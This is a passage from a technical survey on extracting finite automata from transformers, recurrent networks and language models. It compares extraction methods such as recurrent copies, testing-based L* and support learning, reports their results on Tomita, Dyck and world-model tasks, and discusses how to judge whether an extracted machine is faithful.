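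Position does cause trouble when it keeps changing the vector after the target machine has returned to an earlier state. The network may then continue 01 and 0101 differently, although they are equivalent in the target language. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests for this kind of inconsistency through behaviour, whatever its cause. It trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. One test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same state, and a companion test uses routes that reach different states. By these measures the models were far from having learnt the street map, although nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal. A recurrent copy that merged all the routes to a given state would misdescribe the transformer, because the copy's map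 would be better than the transformer's.

### Following another network's states

*Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) uses a transformer to train a recurrent network, aiming for better recurrent networks rather than automata. A transformer encoder turns each prefix into a memory vector mₜ, from which a decoder predicts the future outputs. The recurrent network f learns single steps by minimising the squared difference between f(mₜ, xₜ₊₁) and mₜ₊₁.

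This loss also adjusts the encoder, so that each memory becomes easier to predict from the previous one. But if the goal is to explain an existing transformer, adjusting its encoder changes the thing to be explained. The researchers tried blocking the adjustment on a task where the network has to retrieve one item from much earlier in the string. Training then succeeded only if the decoder had to predict far enough ahead to reach the answer, because with a shorter horizon nothing forced the early memories to contain the item.

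Similarly, the vector of a classifier trained on membership in (01)\* need not separate half from dead. A recurrent network that had to reproduce this vector at every step, and had no other memory, would lose the distinction too. A recurrent network with its own hidden vector can keep the distinction and still give the right labels, so the copy may distinguish states that the transformer's final vector does not.

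Copies also drift when they run alone. During training, f starts each step from the encoder's memory, but alone it starts from its own last prediction, so small errors accumulate. Further training on its own predictions reduced the drift. However, a network's error on a single step only partly predicted how far it would drift over many steps, so checking a copy one symbol at a time is a weak test of its accuracy on long strings.

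On a task that involved tracking the contents of a stack, the transformer did better than its recurrent student at the training lengths but much worse on longer strings. The student is the better network for most purposes, but it is a poor substitute for the transformer in extraction, because the two differ on longer strings, where one would want to know how the transformer fails.

### Three agreement rates

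Zhang and colleagues' chain has three links, each with an agreement rate:

- **language and transformer:** the share of test strings that the transformer labels correctly
- **transformer and copy:** the share on which these two networks give the same label
- **copy and DFA:** the share on which the extracted machine gives the same label as the recurrent network

None of these compares the DFA with the transformer. Suppose that, out of 100 strings, the transformer mislabels 10, the copy differs from the transformer on 6, and the DFA differs from the copy on 4 others. With only two labels, changing a wrong answer makes it right, so the outcome depends on where the changes fall:

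| Out of 100 strings | All changes fall on the transformer's mistakes | All changes fall elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer is right | 90 | 90 |
| Copy agrees with transformer | 94 | 94 |
| DFA agrees with copy | 96 | 96 |
| Copy is right | 96 | 84 |
| DFA is right | 100 | 80 |
| DFA agrees with transformer | 90 | 90 |

The three rates are the same in the middle and right-hand columns. In the middle column the errors cancel, so the DFA makes no mistakes and shows none of the transformer's ten. In the right-hand column the errors compound, and the DFA is wrong twice as often as the transformer.

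The last row can vary too. If the DFA's 4 disagreements with the copy had fallen among the copy's 6 disagreements with the transformer, the DFA would have agreed with the transformer on 98 strings instead of 90. The DFA's agreement with the transformer is the rate that shows whether the DFA describes it, and one can measure it directly by running both on the same test strings.

The choice of strings also matters. Only one of the roughly one million binary strings of length 20 is in Tomita 1, so a DFA that rejects everything would agree with a perfect transformer on all but one of them.

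### Tomita and Dyck languages

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to the Tomita grammars and to Dyck languages. A faithful copy can only reproduce what the transformer has learnt, and how well transformers learn these languages varies widely. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers to predict next symbols on strings of up to 50 symbols. They counted a string as correct only if the predictions were right at every position, which is stricter than checking one label per string. The figures below are percentages of strings, and "longer" means strings of roughly 51 to 100 symbols.

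| Language | Training lengths | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1, 2 and 7, D₁ | 100 | 100 |
| Tomita 4 | 100 | 92.4 |
| Tomita 3 | 75.4 | 10.8 |
| Tomita 5 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Tomita 6 | 88.8 | 0 |
| D₂ | 74.6 | 3.1 |
| D₄ | 90.2 | 3.3 |

LSTMs scored 100% throughout. Other transformers have generalised on brackets with bounded nesting depth, so the low scores for D₂ and D₄ are due to these particular transformers rather than the languages.

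On the languages in the top row, the target machine describes the transformer correctly on everything tested, so the transformer showed no mistakes that a recurrent copy could distort. The match is nearly as good on Tomita 4 (no three 0s in a row). Its four-state machine matches the transformer at the training lengths, but on about one in thirteen longer strings, the transformer makes a mistake that the machine doesn't predict.

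Tomita 4 is also evidence against treating position as a nuisance, since C-RASP can express it only with the added positional operations. C-RASP cannot express Tomita 3 even with these operations, according to *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024).

A copy is most likely to mislead on Tomita 3. The transformer makes at least one error in a quarter of the strings at training lengths and in nine out of ten longer strings, while an LSTM learns the target easily. An LSTM trained to imitate this transformer could reproduce its mistakes, or it could learn the simple rule that fits most of the labels. In that case, step two would return the correct five-state machine for a transformer that hasn't learnt the language.

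If the copy did reproduce the mistakes, extraction might still not produce a readable machine. One of Weiss and colleagues' own recurrent networks yielded a 134-state DFA whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. They suspected that no small DFA could represent what the network had learnt.

### Whose states are they?

Adriaensen and Maene object that Zhang and colleagues' method divides up the recurrent copy's vectors, so the DFA is aligned with the copy and not with the transformer. They consider the copy redundant because a transformer that recognises a regular language must already simulate a state. Their direct extraction shows that one can get a machine without a copy. It doesn't show that the machine is faithful, because the method also returned the target machine for transformers that made mistakes.

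The best defence of the copy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If the copy and the transformer label every string the same way, they have the same learnt language and therefore the same smallest DFA. For someone who only wants to know which strings the transformer accepts, it doesn't matter which network's vectors guided the search. The direct method's own alignment is also weaker than it sounds, because L\* builds its states from the network's answers and uses the vectors only to look for counterexamples.

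This reply is sound, but in some cases a recurrent copy that agrees exactly with the transformer would have to be enormous. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) construct a family of transformers in which each attention head reads one top-scoring position. The transformers' size grows only polynomially with a parameter n, but the shortest string each one accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) symbols. A DFA that accepts anything accepts some string shorter than its number of states, so for n = 10 an equivalent DFA needs more than 2¹⁰²⁴ states. A recurrent network whose hidden vector has B bits in total has at most 2ᴮ states, so it needs more than 1,024 bits. The required size is doubly exponential in n for the DFA and exponential for the recurrent network.

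They also prove that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same language is EXPSPACE-complete, so no exact check can be efficient in the worst case. But these transformers implement gigantic counters, and nothing suggests that training on Tomita grammars produces anything similar.

The more ordinary problem is that trained copies don't match the networks they copy. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) distinguishes a student's fidelity (how often it matches the teacher) from its accuracy on new data. In its experiments with image classifiers, students often predicted quite differently from their teachers even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that researchers should treat distillation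 as a lossy transformation and report what is lost.

Good agreement on familiar strings doesn't rule this out. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on brackets of 20 types nested up to ten deep, then built simplified versions of them. One version kept only four dimensions of the second layer's queries and keys. It made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training, but diverged considerably on new patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly. Another version put all the second layer's attention on the top-scoring position and did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting. Both versions reused nearly all of the transformer's weights, so there is even less reason to expect a recurrent network trained from scratch to fail on the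 same strings as the transformer.

### When a copy is worth training

The objection about alignment is decisive if the aim is to find the states inside the transformer, for example to change one and observe the effect. The copy's hidden vectors don't show where the transformer stores anything.

A copy is more useful when the direct search fails, because a recurrent copy that gives the right labels after every continuation has to distinguish even those states that the transformer's final vector merges. A copy can also be faster. To label every prefix of a 100-symbol string, an encoder without a causal mask has to process 5,151 positions, counting the marker, while a recurrent network needs 100 updates. The saving is much smaller for a causal transformer, and in either case training the copy also takes time. If someone intends to replace the transformer with the recurrent network, the recurrent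 network's DFA is the relevant one anyway.

Extraction could also use a copy without trusting its answers. The copy's vectors could guide the search while the transformer answers all membership queries and checks every proposed counterexample. A bad copy could then make the search miss a mistake, as the direct search already does, but it could not put a wrong answer into the table.

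## Can a machine be extracted from a language model's outputs alone?

The L\*-based methods described so far need a network's internal vectors only to guide the search for counterexamples. Testing the network on well-chosen strings can replace that search, and it works for any architecture, including transformers, which lack a one-step update. The difficulty is choosing strings that will reveal when the extracted machine is wrong.

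### Tests in place of the equivalence query

The simplest choice is random strings. Suppose the learner wants confidence 1 − δ that the final machine disagrees with the network on at most a share ε of them. Muškardin (2024), in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, gives the number of tests for the r-th equivalence query as

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + r ln 2).

A machine with error above ε passes all the tests in query r with probability at most δ/2ʳ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ over all queries. With ε = δ = 0.01, the first query needs 530 strings. The guarantee covers only strings drawn the same way as the tests.

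Muškardin instead uses the current hypothesis to choose the tests. One method takes a random walk through the hypothesis, balancing steps that change state against steps that don't, and compares the hypothesis's output with the network's after every symbol. Another returns to states that L\* has already found and tries new paths from them. This helps with a language like Tomita 1 (1\*), where nearly every random string reaches the dead state within a few symbols.

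To compare the methods, Muškardin trained recurrent networks on the Tomita grammars until they made no mistakes on the training and validation strings, then gave each extraction up to 500 seconds. The table shows how many states each method found in a representative run.

| Tomita | Target | Vector-guided search | Random tests | Hypothesis-guided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
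| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

The extra states reflect real differences in the network's behavior, since L\* separates two prefixes only if the network treats them differently. The first two methods accepted the correct five-state machine for Tomita 3 even though the network makes mistakes. Adriaensen and Maene's search did the same for some transformers. Finding a network's first mistake took up to 7,000 tests, and finding later ones took far fewer.

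### The TAYSIR competition

In TAYSIR, a 2023 competition, teams had to replace 21 trained networks (11 classifiers and 10 language models) with simpler models. Half of the score depended on how closely a model matched the network's outputs, and the rest on memory and computing time. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

*Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023), the winning entry, combined systematic testing with L\* and a related algorithm called KV. It had the lowest or joint-lowest error on 10 of the 11 classifiers and the best score on 9 of the 10 language models. KV takes about one round per state, so it is easy to stop early. This helps when a network's behaviour isn't regular and learning would never finish.

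Only two of the 21 networks were transformers. One was a single-layer classifier with 12 numbers per position. A two-state DFA matched it on every test string, but two other teams also made no errors. The other was an eight-layer language model whose outputs were numbers between 0 and 1. Muškardin and colleagues sorted the outputs for the validation strings, divided them into 20 groups of equal size, and used the groups as the labels of a Moore machine. The resulting machine had 1,412 states, and its mean squared error was 28% lower than that of the organisers' simple baseline. The competition is therefore good evidence for testing as a method but weak evidence about transformers.

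It is hard to judge an extraction by its error rate. For network 6, a recurrent network, the winners found 18 states, and stronger tests produced many more counterexamples. The second-placed team tested random strings of 22 symbols and stopped at two states (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023, *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*). On the competition's test strings, the 18-state machine made two errors per 100,000 and the two-state machine made one.

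Network 1 had learnt a regular language with 99.8% accuracy. The winners' machine for it had 7,708 states and disagreed with the network on 7.5% of the test strings. The target DFA, which the teams never saw, would have disagreed on only about 0.2%, assuming the organisers used the same strings to measure both. A machine that reproduces only some of a network's mistakes can describe the network's usual behaviour less accurately than one that leaves them all out.

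### Which strings can a language model generate?

A classifier accepts or rejects each string, but a language model gives only probabilities for the next symbol. Softmax never makes a probability exactly zero, so in principle the model can generate any string, but people often use a sampling rule that removes unlikely symbols at each step. Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026), in *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, extract a DFA for the set of strings that remain possible, which they call the truncated support.

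Their main experiments use a rule called min-p with a threshold of 0.05. It keeps a symbol if its probability is at least 0.05 times that of the most probable symbol. Here is how it might work for a model trained on (01)\*, with invented probabilities:

| Prefix | 0 | 1 | End | Cut-off | Next-symbol label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.030 | 1 0 1 |
| 010 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0 1 0 |

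A string is in the truncated support if truncation keeps each of its symbols as a possible next symbol after the preceding prefix, and keeps the end marker after the whole string. Answering a membership query means running the model on the string and checking these conditions. The same run gives the next-symbol labels for every prefix. The method needs the model's next-symbol probabilities as well as its generated text, but not its internal vectors.

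A next-symbol label should show whether the symbol can lead to a complete string, but the cut shows only whether the model may generate that symbol next. The two agree if generation always ends eventually. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (Carrasco, Mayr et al., 2024) gives an example where it doesn't. Keeping only the two most probable symbols removes the end marker from every string that starts with b, so 70% of attempts to generate a string never finish.

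### Why next-symbol labels are enough

A language model naturally supplies examples only of strings it can generate. Examples from 1\* cannot distinguish it from the language of all binary strings, because every string in 1\* belongs to both. Labelling each prefix as inside or outside the language doesn't help, because every prefix of a string in 1\* is also in both languages.

Next-symbol labels can distinguish 1\* from the language of all strings with a single example, the empty string, because a 0 may follow it only in the language of all strings.

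Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that this works for any wrong hypothesis, as long as the target language contains at least one string. Take a string z on which the hypothesis and the target disagree. There are three possibilities:

- The target accepts z. Then z is itself a positive example that the hypothesis gets wrong.
- The target rejects z but accepts some longer string zs. Then zs is a positive example, and the hypothesis wrongly accepts its prefix z.
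- The target rejects z and everything that starts with it. Then some symbol of z takes the target into its dead state. The prefix just before that symbol can still be completed in another way, which gives a positive example. Its labels forbid the fatal symbol, but the hypothesis allows it.

Learning can be inefficient even when the learner has enough information and can ask for the labels of any string. Consider the language of all binary strings that end in a secret sequence of 40 symbols. Its DFA has only 41 states. Any prefix can be completed by adding the secret sequence, so the labels always allow both symbols next. The learner can only use the labels that show whether each prefix is in the language, and a query of 100 symbols rules out fewer than 100 of the roughly 10¹² possible sequences. A language model that has learnt this language, however, can generate a string that ends in the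 secret sequence.

### Turning a wrong label into a counterexample

L\*ₙₛₚ, the extension of L\*, starts by sampling labelled strings from the model. It builds a hypothesis from membership queries, as L\* does, then compares the hypothesis's labels with the model's at every prefix of every sample. If the two disagree about whether a prefix is in the language, that prefix is an ordinary counterexample. If they disagree about whether a symbol a may follow a prefix u, there are two cases.

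**The hypothesis allows a, but the model doesn't.** The algorithm searches for the shortest continuation s such that the hypothesis accepts uas. The model rejects uas, so this string is a counterexample.

In the earlier example of learning (01)\*, the first hypothesis had two states and wrongly accepted 11. It allows a 1 after the empty string, but according to the model's label, 1 cannot come next. The shortest string starting with 1 that the hypothesis accepts is 11, which is the counterexample we had to assume the teacher would supply.

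If the model allows a after u but the hypothesis doesn't, the algorithm prompts the model with ua and lets it generate a continuation y. The model accepts uay, but the hypothesis is in its dead state after ua and rejects it.

This happens with Tomita 2, which is (10)\*. If L\* tries 0 first, its first hypothesis accepts only the empty string and treats 1 as a dead end. The model allows a 1, so the algorithm prompts it with 1 and gets 10. That one generated string leads to the correct three-state machine.

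Each wrong label therefore requires generating at most one string and, like any counterexample, adds at least one state. The algorithm stops when all of the hypothesis's labels are correct on every sample.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose the support is regular and its smallest DFA has n states. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a DFA that gets every label right for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the strings the model generates. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the longest generated string.

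As with ordinary L\*, learning takes at most n corrections. The number of DFAs with up to n states is also limited, so a seriously wrong one is unlikely to fit a large enough sample. For an 86-state machine over eight symbols, a standard bound requires about 63,000 strings for 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, though the experiments needed far fewer.

It is natural to measure accuracy on strings the model generates, since no one has to invent a distribution of invalid strings. But the guarantee is weak for strings the model rarely generates. The set of strings a trained transformer can generate also may not be a regular language, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

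### Extraction from small transformers

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers with a width of 512 on 11 languages: Tomita 2 to 7, Parity and four bounded Dyck languages. The target machines had between 2 and 86 states. The team ran the extraction with 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 sampled strings, ten times for each sample size. The table gives the average number of states found for eight of the languages.

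| Language | Target | 10 strings | 100 strings | 1,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2, 2) | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Dyck-(2, 4) | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Dyck-(3, 3) | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| Dyck-(4, 3) | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Tomita 7 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Parity | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.3 |

On the Dyck languages, 100 strings were enough to recover the target or come very close. With 1,000 strings, between 83% and 99% of the corrections came from the second case, in which the model completes a string, because L\* treats an unfamiliar sequence of open brackets as a dead end until it is given a way to close it. Parity and Tomita 5 have no dead state, so only the "may end" labels helped on those languages.

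A separate comparison tested whether the extra labels matter. Ordinary L\* received strings labelled only as inside or outside the support, about 99.5% of them inside. It failed to recover any of the three Dyck languages tested, even with 1,000 strings, while L\*ₙₛₚ needed about 10 for Dyck-(2, 2) and about 100 for the other two. This is probably because only strings outside the support can show that a hypothesis accepts too much, and 1,000 samples contain about five of them. However, the comparison didn't give L\* hypothesis-guided tests like Muškardin's, which could have supplied more.

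For Parity, the extracted machine depended on the sample. The transformer had learnt the language imperfectly, although all 1,000 strings it generated in one check were correct. The reported averages imply that, with 1,000 strings, seven of the ten extractions found a wrong label and built a larger machine, which Bhattamishra and colleagues could use to find the model's errors. The other three returned the two-state target.

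Extracting a machine from a poorly trained model is much harder. The model's support typically needs thousands of states, of which the algorithm finds about 1,000 before it becomes too slow, and some runs failed to finish within a day. The slowest step is filling the table, which takes a number of queries proportional to the product of the number of states, the number of columns and the alphabet size. With 1,000 states and 1,000 columns, that is about two million queries for a two-symbol alphabet, and it would be tens of billions for a typical language model's vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

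### Extraction from pretrained language models

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried two pretrained language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They described a language in the prompt, gave some examples, and restricted the output to the language's two symbols and a newline as the end marker. This time they used top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable symbols until their combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.9. They extracted each machine from 100 strings and tested it on 1,000 new ones, counting a string as correct only if every label was right.

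| Language | 1B: states | 1B: machine correct | 1B: target correct | 7B: states | 7B: machine correct | 7B: target correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2 | 10 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tomita 4 | 7 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 35 | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Tomita 7 | 61 | 99.8% | 72.1% | 128 | 96.4% | 76.6% |
| Parity | 31 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 39 | 98.1% | 2.7% |
| Dyck-(1, 4) | 53 | 94.0% | 22.9% | 99 | 97.8% | 73.3% |

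The extracted machines predicted the models' labels far better than the target machines did, except for the 7B model on Tomita 2, which matched its target. A target machine can score zero even when the model's language resembles the target, because every string starts from the empty prefix and one wrong label there makes every string count as wrong. The 1B model's machine for Tomita 2 differed from the target on only two strings.

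The 7B model was closer to the target on Tomita 7 and Dyck-(1, 4), yet its machines were larger, so a larger machine does not necessarily mean a worse model. Extraction failed for two types of bracket nested up to four deep. Fewer than 30% of the 7B model's strings were correctly balanced, and the algorithm found more than 1,000 states without fitting all the samples.

Both models read text one byte at a time, which avoids an ambiguity in tokenisation. Most language models divide text into tokens that can be parts of words, so the same text can correspond to several token sequences. Carrasco and colleagues extracted probabilistic automata from GPT-2 under two tokeniser settings, and the results differed considerably. The most probable subject after "The man was trained in" was medicine under one setting and art under the other.

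An extracted machine describes a model together with its sampling rule, so changing the rule can also change the machine. When Bhattamishra and colleagues raised the top-p threshold from 0.9 to 0.95, the 1B model's machine for Tomita 2 differed from the target on more than 500 strings instead of two.

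## What does an extracted machine show that accuracy does not?

An extracted machine can show the rule that produces a transformer's mistakes, provided the mistakes come from the transformer and not from the extraction. An accuracy score shows only how many mistakes there are.

### Two causes of a wrong machine

Suppose someone trains a transformer on (01)\* and extracts a machine that has two states instead of three and wrongly accepts 11. Adriaensen and Maene point out that a machine can be wrong because the transformer learnt another language or because the extraction misdescribes the transformer. Running the transformer on 11 shows which happened here. If the transformer accepts 11, the machine describes it correctly on that string. If it rejects 11, the extraction is wrong, and L\* can use 11 as a counterexample to improve the machine.

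The same procedure works for any target:

1. Find a string on which the extracted machine and the target DFA differ.
2. Run the transformer on that string.
3. If its answer matches the machine's, the learnt language differs from the target. If its answer matches the target's, the extraction is wrong there.

With more than two labels, the transformer's answer may match neither, and then both the transformer and the extraction are wrong.

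L\* never finds more states than the learnt language needs, so if the extracted machine has more states than the smallest DFA for the target language, the transformer must have learnt a different language. If the machine has fewer states, either the transformer learnt a different language or L\* missed some states.

The procedure works only if the machine and the target differ on some string, so it can't help when the extraction returns the target itself, as it did for some faulty networks trained on D₂ and Parity. Finding those networks' mistakes requires comparing each network with its machine on new strings, especially long ones.

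### Training only on valid strings

In a second set of experiments, Adriaensen and Maene trained the same kind of one-layer network only on strings in the language. They generated the strings by random walks through the target DFA with its dead state removed, keeping only walks that ended in an accepting state. The test strings still included invalid ones. As before, accuracy covers the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings, and the "machine" columns compare the extracted machine with the network.

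| Language | Dead state | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: machine | Correct length: network | Correct length: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | 0.417 | 1.000 | 42.667 | 101.000 |
| Ones | yes | 0.000 | 1.000 | 10.167 | 101.000 |
| (01)\* | yes | 0.000 | 1.000 | 17.000 | 97.000 |
| D₂ | yes | 0.000 | 0.621 | 10.583 | 35.333 |
| G₂ | no | 1.000 | 1.000 | 101.000 | 101.000 |
| G₃ | no | 0.992 | 0.992 | 93.750 | 93.750 |
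| Parity | no | 0.471 | 0.517 | 15.458 | 15.917 |

Results for the languages without a dead state were similar to those with mixed training data. The network gets a label for every prefix of a training string, and in these languages every string is a prefix of some valid string. The training data therefore include rejected prefixes as well as accepted ones. In a language with a dead state, the training data never include a prefix that reaches that state.

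For First, Ones and (01)\*, the extracted machines were the target machines without the dead state. The figures for First, an accuracy of 0.417 and an average correct length of 42.7, fit this exactly. A network would get them if 41.7% of the test strings started with 1 and it labelled every prefix of those strings correctly, but was wrong from the first symbol onwards on strings starting with 0.

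The machine extracted for Ones (1\*) shows that the network learnt to accept every string, which its accuracy of 0.000 doesn't reveal. This simple rule is correct on all the training data, because no training string for this language contains a 0. If the training strings had 32 symbols, as in the main experiment, the training sets for 1\* and (01)\* each consisted of 10,000 copies of a single string. Such data can't determine what a network should do after an invalid symbol. Adriaensen and Maene connect the outcome to the known bias of transformers towards functions of low sensitivity, since the languages learnt here are less sensitive than the targets.

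All three extractions for D₂ timed out, so it is unclear what those networks learnt. For (01)\*, Adriaensen and Maene report recovering the exact target in two of three runs, which conflicts with their other figures. The extracted machines agreed with the networks at all of the last ten positions, whereas the target would have disagreed at all ten. They were probably counting matches to the target without its dead state.

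### A perfect score for the wrong machine

Many experiments on next-symbol prediction use a measure called sequence accuracy. It counts a string as accepted if the network predicted that each symbol was possible at its position and that the string could end after the last one. If the string contains a symbol the network predicted to be impossible, it is rejected regardless of the network's later predictions.

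The states of G₂, the corridor with two squares, can be named start and half and given the next-symbol labels of (01)\*. On the string 011, G₂ then compares with the target as follows, where each label lists its bits in the order 0, 1, end.

| Prefix read | ε | 0 | 01 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target: state | start | half | start | dead |
| Target: label | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| Corridor: state | start | half | start | start |
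| Corridor: label | 1 0 1 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |

The corridor machine's label after 011 is wrong, and the last bit of that label marks 011 as a valid string. The machine is still counted as correct under sequence accuracy because its label after 01 had already ruled out another 1. The same happens with every invalid string that reaches the correct machine's dead state, since the string must take a forbidden step from start or half, and the corridor machine labels both states correctly. It therefore has perfect sequence accuracy even though it has no dead state.

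Training on valid strings could also produce this machine, because its labels are correct for every prefix of every string in (01)\*. Adriaensen and Maene argue more generally that Gₙ, with suitable labels, gets perfect sequence accuracy on Dₙ₋₁, but they did not measure how often trained networks rely on this.

How much this matters depends on the use. With these labels, a language model that never generates a forbidden symbol would produce only strings in (01)\*. But someone who uses the final label to decide whether the whole string is in the language would get wrong answers. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal reported perfect scores for (01)\* in 2020, but they trained those networks only on valid strings, so the scores are not evidence that the networks formed a dead state.

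### Searching for errors with a product automaton

A product automaton can compare two DFAs on all strings at once. It runs both machines in parallel on the same string, and its state is the pair of states they have reached. It accepts when exactly one of the two accepts, so its language is the set of strings on which they differ. A breadth-first search through the pairs finds these strings in order of length. For (01)\* and the corridor machine above, the search finds the string 1 after one step.

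Bhattamishra and colleagues used this search on machines extracted from transformers that had not learnt their targets perfectly. The table gives one error for each language.

| Language | States: target | States: extracted | String | Transformer's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 2 | 26 | 0010000000000 | rejects a string with one 1 |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 28 | 01100110010101011010101001 | accepts 13 0s and 13 1s |
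| Dyck-(2, 2) | 8 | 189 |\[\]()()()\[\]()\[\]\] | accepts an extra closing bracket |
| Dyck-(3, 3) | 41 | 87 | {{()\[\]\[\]\[\]}(){} | accepts an unclosed bracket |

When the researchers sampled 1,000 strings from each of these transformers, every string was in the target language. But sampling can miss an invalid symbol that the model allows but rarely picks, and it cannot reveal a valid string that the model does not allow, like the one for Parity. The extraction uses the next-symbol labels, which include symbols the model did not pick, and a few wrong labels were enough to make L\* produce the larger machines.

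For Parity, the extraction took 10 seconds, and the search then took 16 seconds to find 1,000 strings on which the machine and the target differ. Running the transformer on these strings showed that 987 were the transformer's errors and the other 13 were errors in the extracted machine. Longer training removed the errors for Tomita 5 and the Dyck languages, but the researchers kept the imperfect Parity model as an illustration.

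The search also worked on the two pretrained language models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For each language, the researchers checked up to 500 of the shortest strings on which the extracted machine differed from the target. The models misclassified at least 91% of these strings for Parity and the Tomita grammars, and 83% to 85% for brackets nested up to four deep. Many of the bracket strings were longer than the samples used for extraction, and the machine is less reliable at those lengths.

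A product of the two models' machines shows where the models differ. On Tomita 7 (0\*1\*0\*1\*), the smaller model accepted strings with too many alternations, such as 101010, while the larger one wrongly rejected some simple strings, such as 00000. Of the first 100 bracket strings on which the machines differed, the smaller model was wrong on 99. The researchers found these machines largely unreadable as diagrams but could still search them.

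Errors of omission and errors of inclusion may need different methods. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) look only for inclusion errors, in models trained on chess games. They construct sequences of legal moves designed to make the model predict an illegal one. They focus on inclusion errors because theoretical results suggest that a model trained on sample sequences can at best learn to generate only valid sequences, without being able to generate every valid sequence.

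### Testing equivalent prefixes

For some targets, L\* would never finish. In the Manhattan taxi data, a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so 4,580 intersections give about 21 million states. Vafa and colleagues instead sample pairs of prefixes and test whether the model treats them as the target DFA does. They count a continuation as allowed if the model gives every symbol in it a probability above a threshold, usually 0.01.

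The **compression** test uses two prefixes that reach the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. It samples 30 continuations after one prefix and checks whether the model also allows them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the model allows all 30 and 0 otherwise. Since 30 samples can miss a difference, the average score overestimates how consistent the model is.

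**Distinction** uses prefixes s₁ and s₂ that reach different states. The boundary between the states is the set of shortest continuations that are valid after s₁ but not after s₂. Recall is the share of this boundary that the model allows after s₁ but not after s₂. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is actually valid after s₁ but not after s₂.

The boundary matters because different states can have the same next symbols, as depths one and two do in D₃ (brackets nested up to three deep). Two closing brackets are valid at depth two but not at depth one, so that continuation is on the boundary. Vafa and colleagues give a more extreme example, a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until the columns are full. With 1,000 rows, a model that always gives the seven columns equal probability picks a legal move in more than 99% of states, although it does not track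 the disks. Because it treats all prefixes alike, its compression is perfect but its distinction recall is 0, so neither score is enough alone.

The taxi models scored as follows:

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read from vector | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
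| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random walks distinguished different states almost perfectly, but for half the states it failed at compression, which means treating equivalent routes alike. Its compression score was 100% when the test used continuations of only one symbol.

The result extended beyond maps to the board game Othello. Two Othello models did similarly well on next moves, but the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 on compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the synthetic model still completed 97% of games legally, and the championship model only 5%.

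### What lowers the compression score

Later researchers used the tests to compare training methods. Teoh and colleagues trained taxi models for six passes over the random-walk data instead of one. All of the models scored 100% on legal next turns, but their compression scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.71. The model that also learnt to predict its own next vector scored highest. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several symbols ahead brought routes with a shared future closer together but slightly lowered distinction precision.

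Scores from different papers may not be comparable. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) ran the original test code on two of Teoh and colleagues' models and got 0.523 and 0.556, not the reported 0.65 and 0.71. Zhang, Du and colleagues use the names "compression" and "distinction" for the overlap between the sets of neurons that two inputs activate, so their scores near 1 for transformers that write out each state are not results on Vafa and colleagues' tests.

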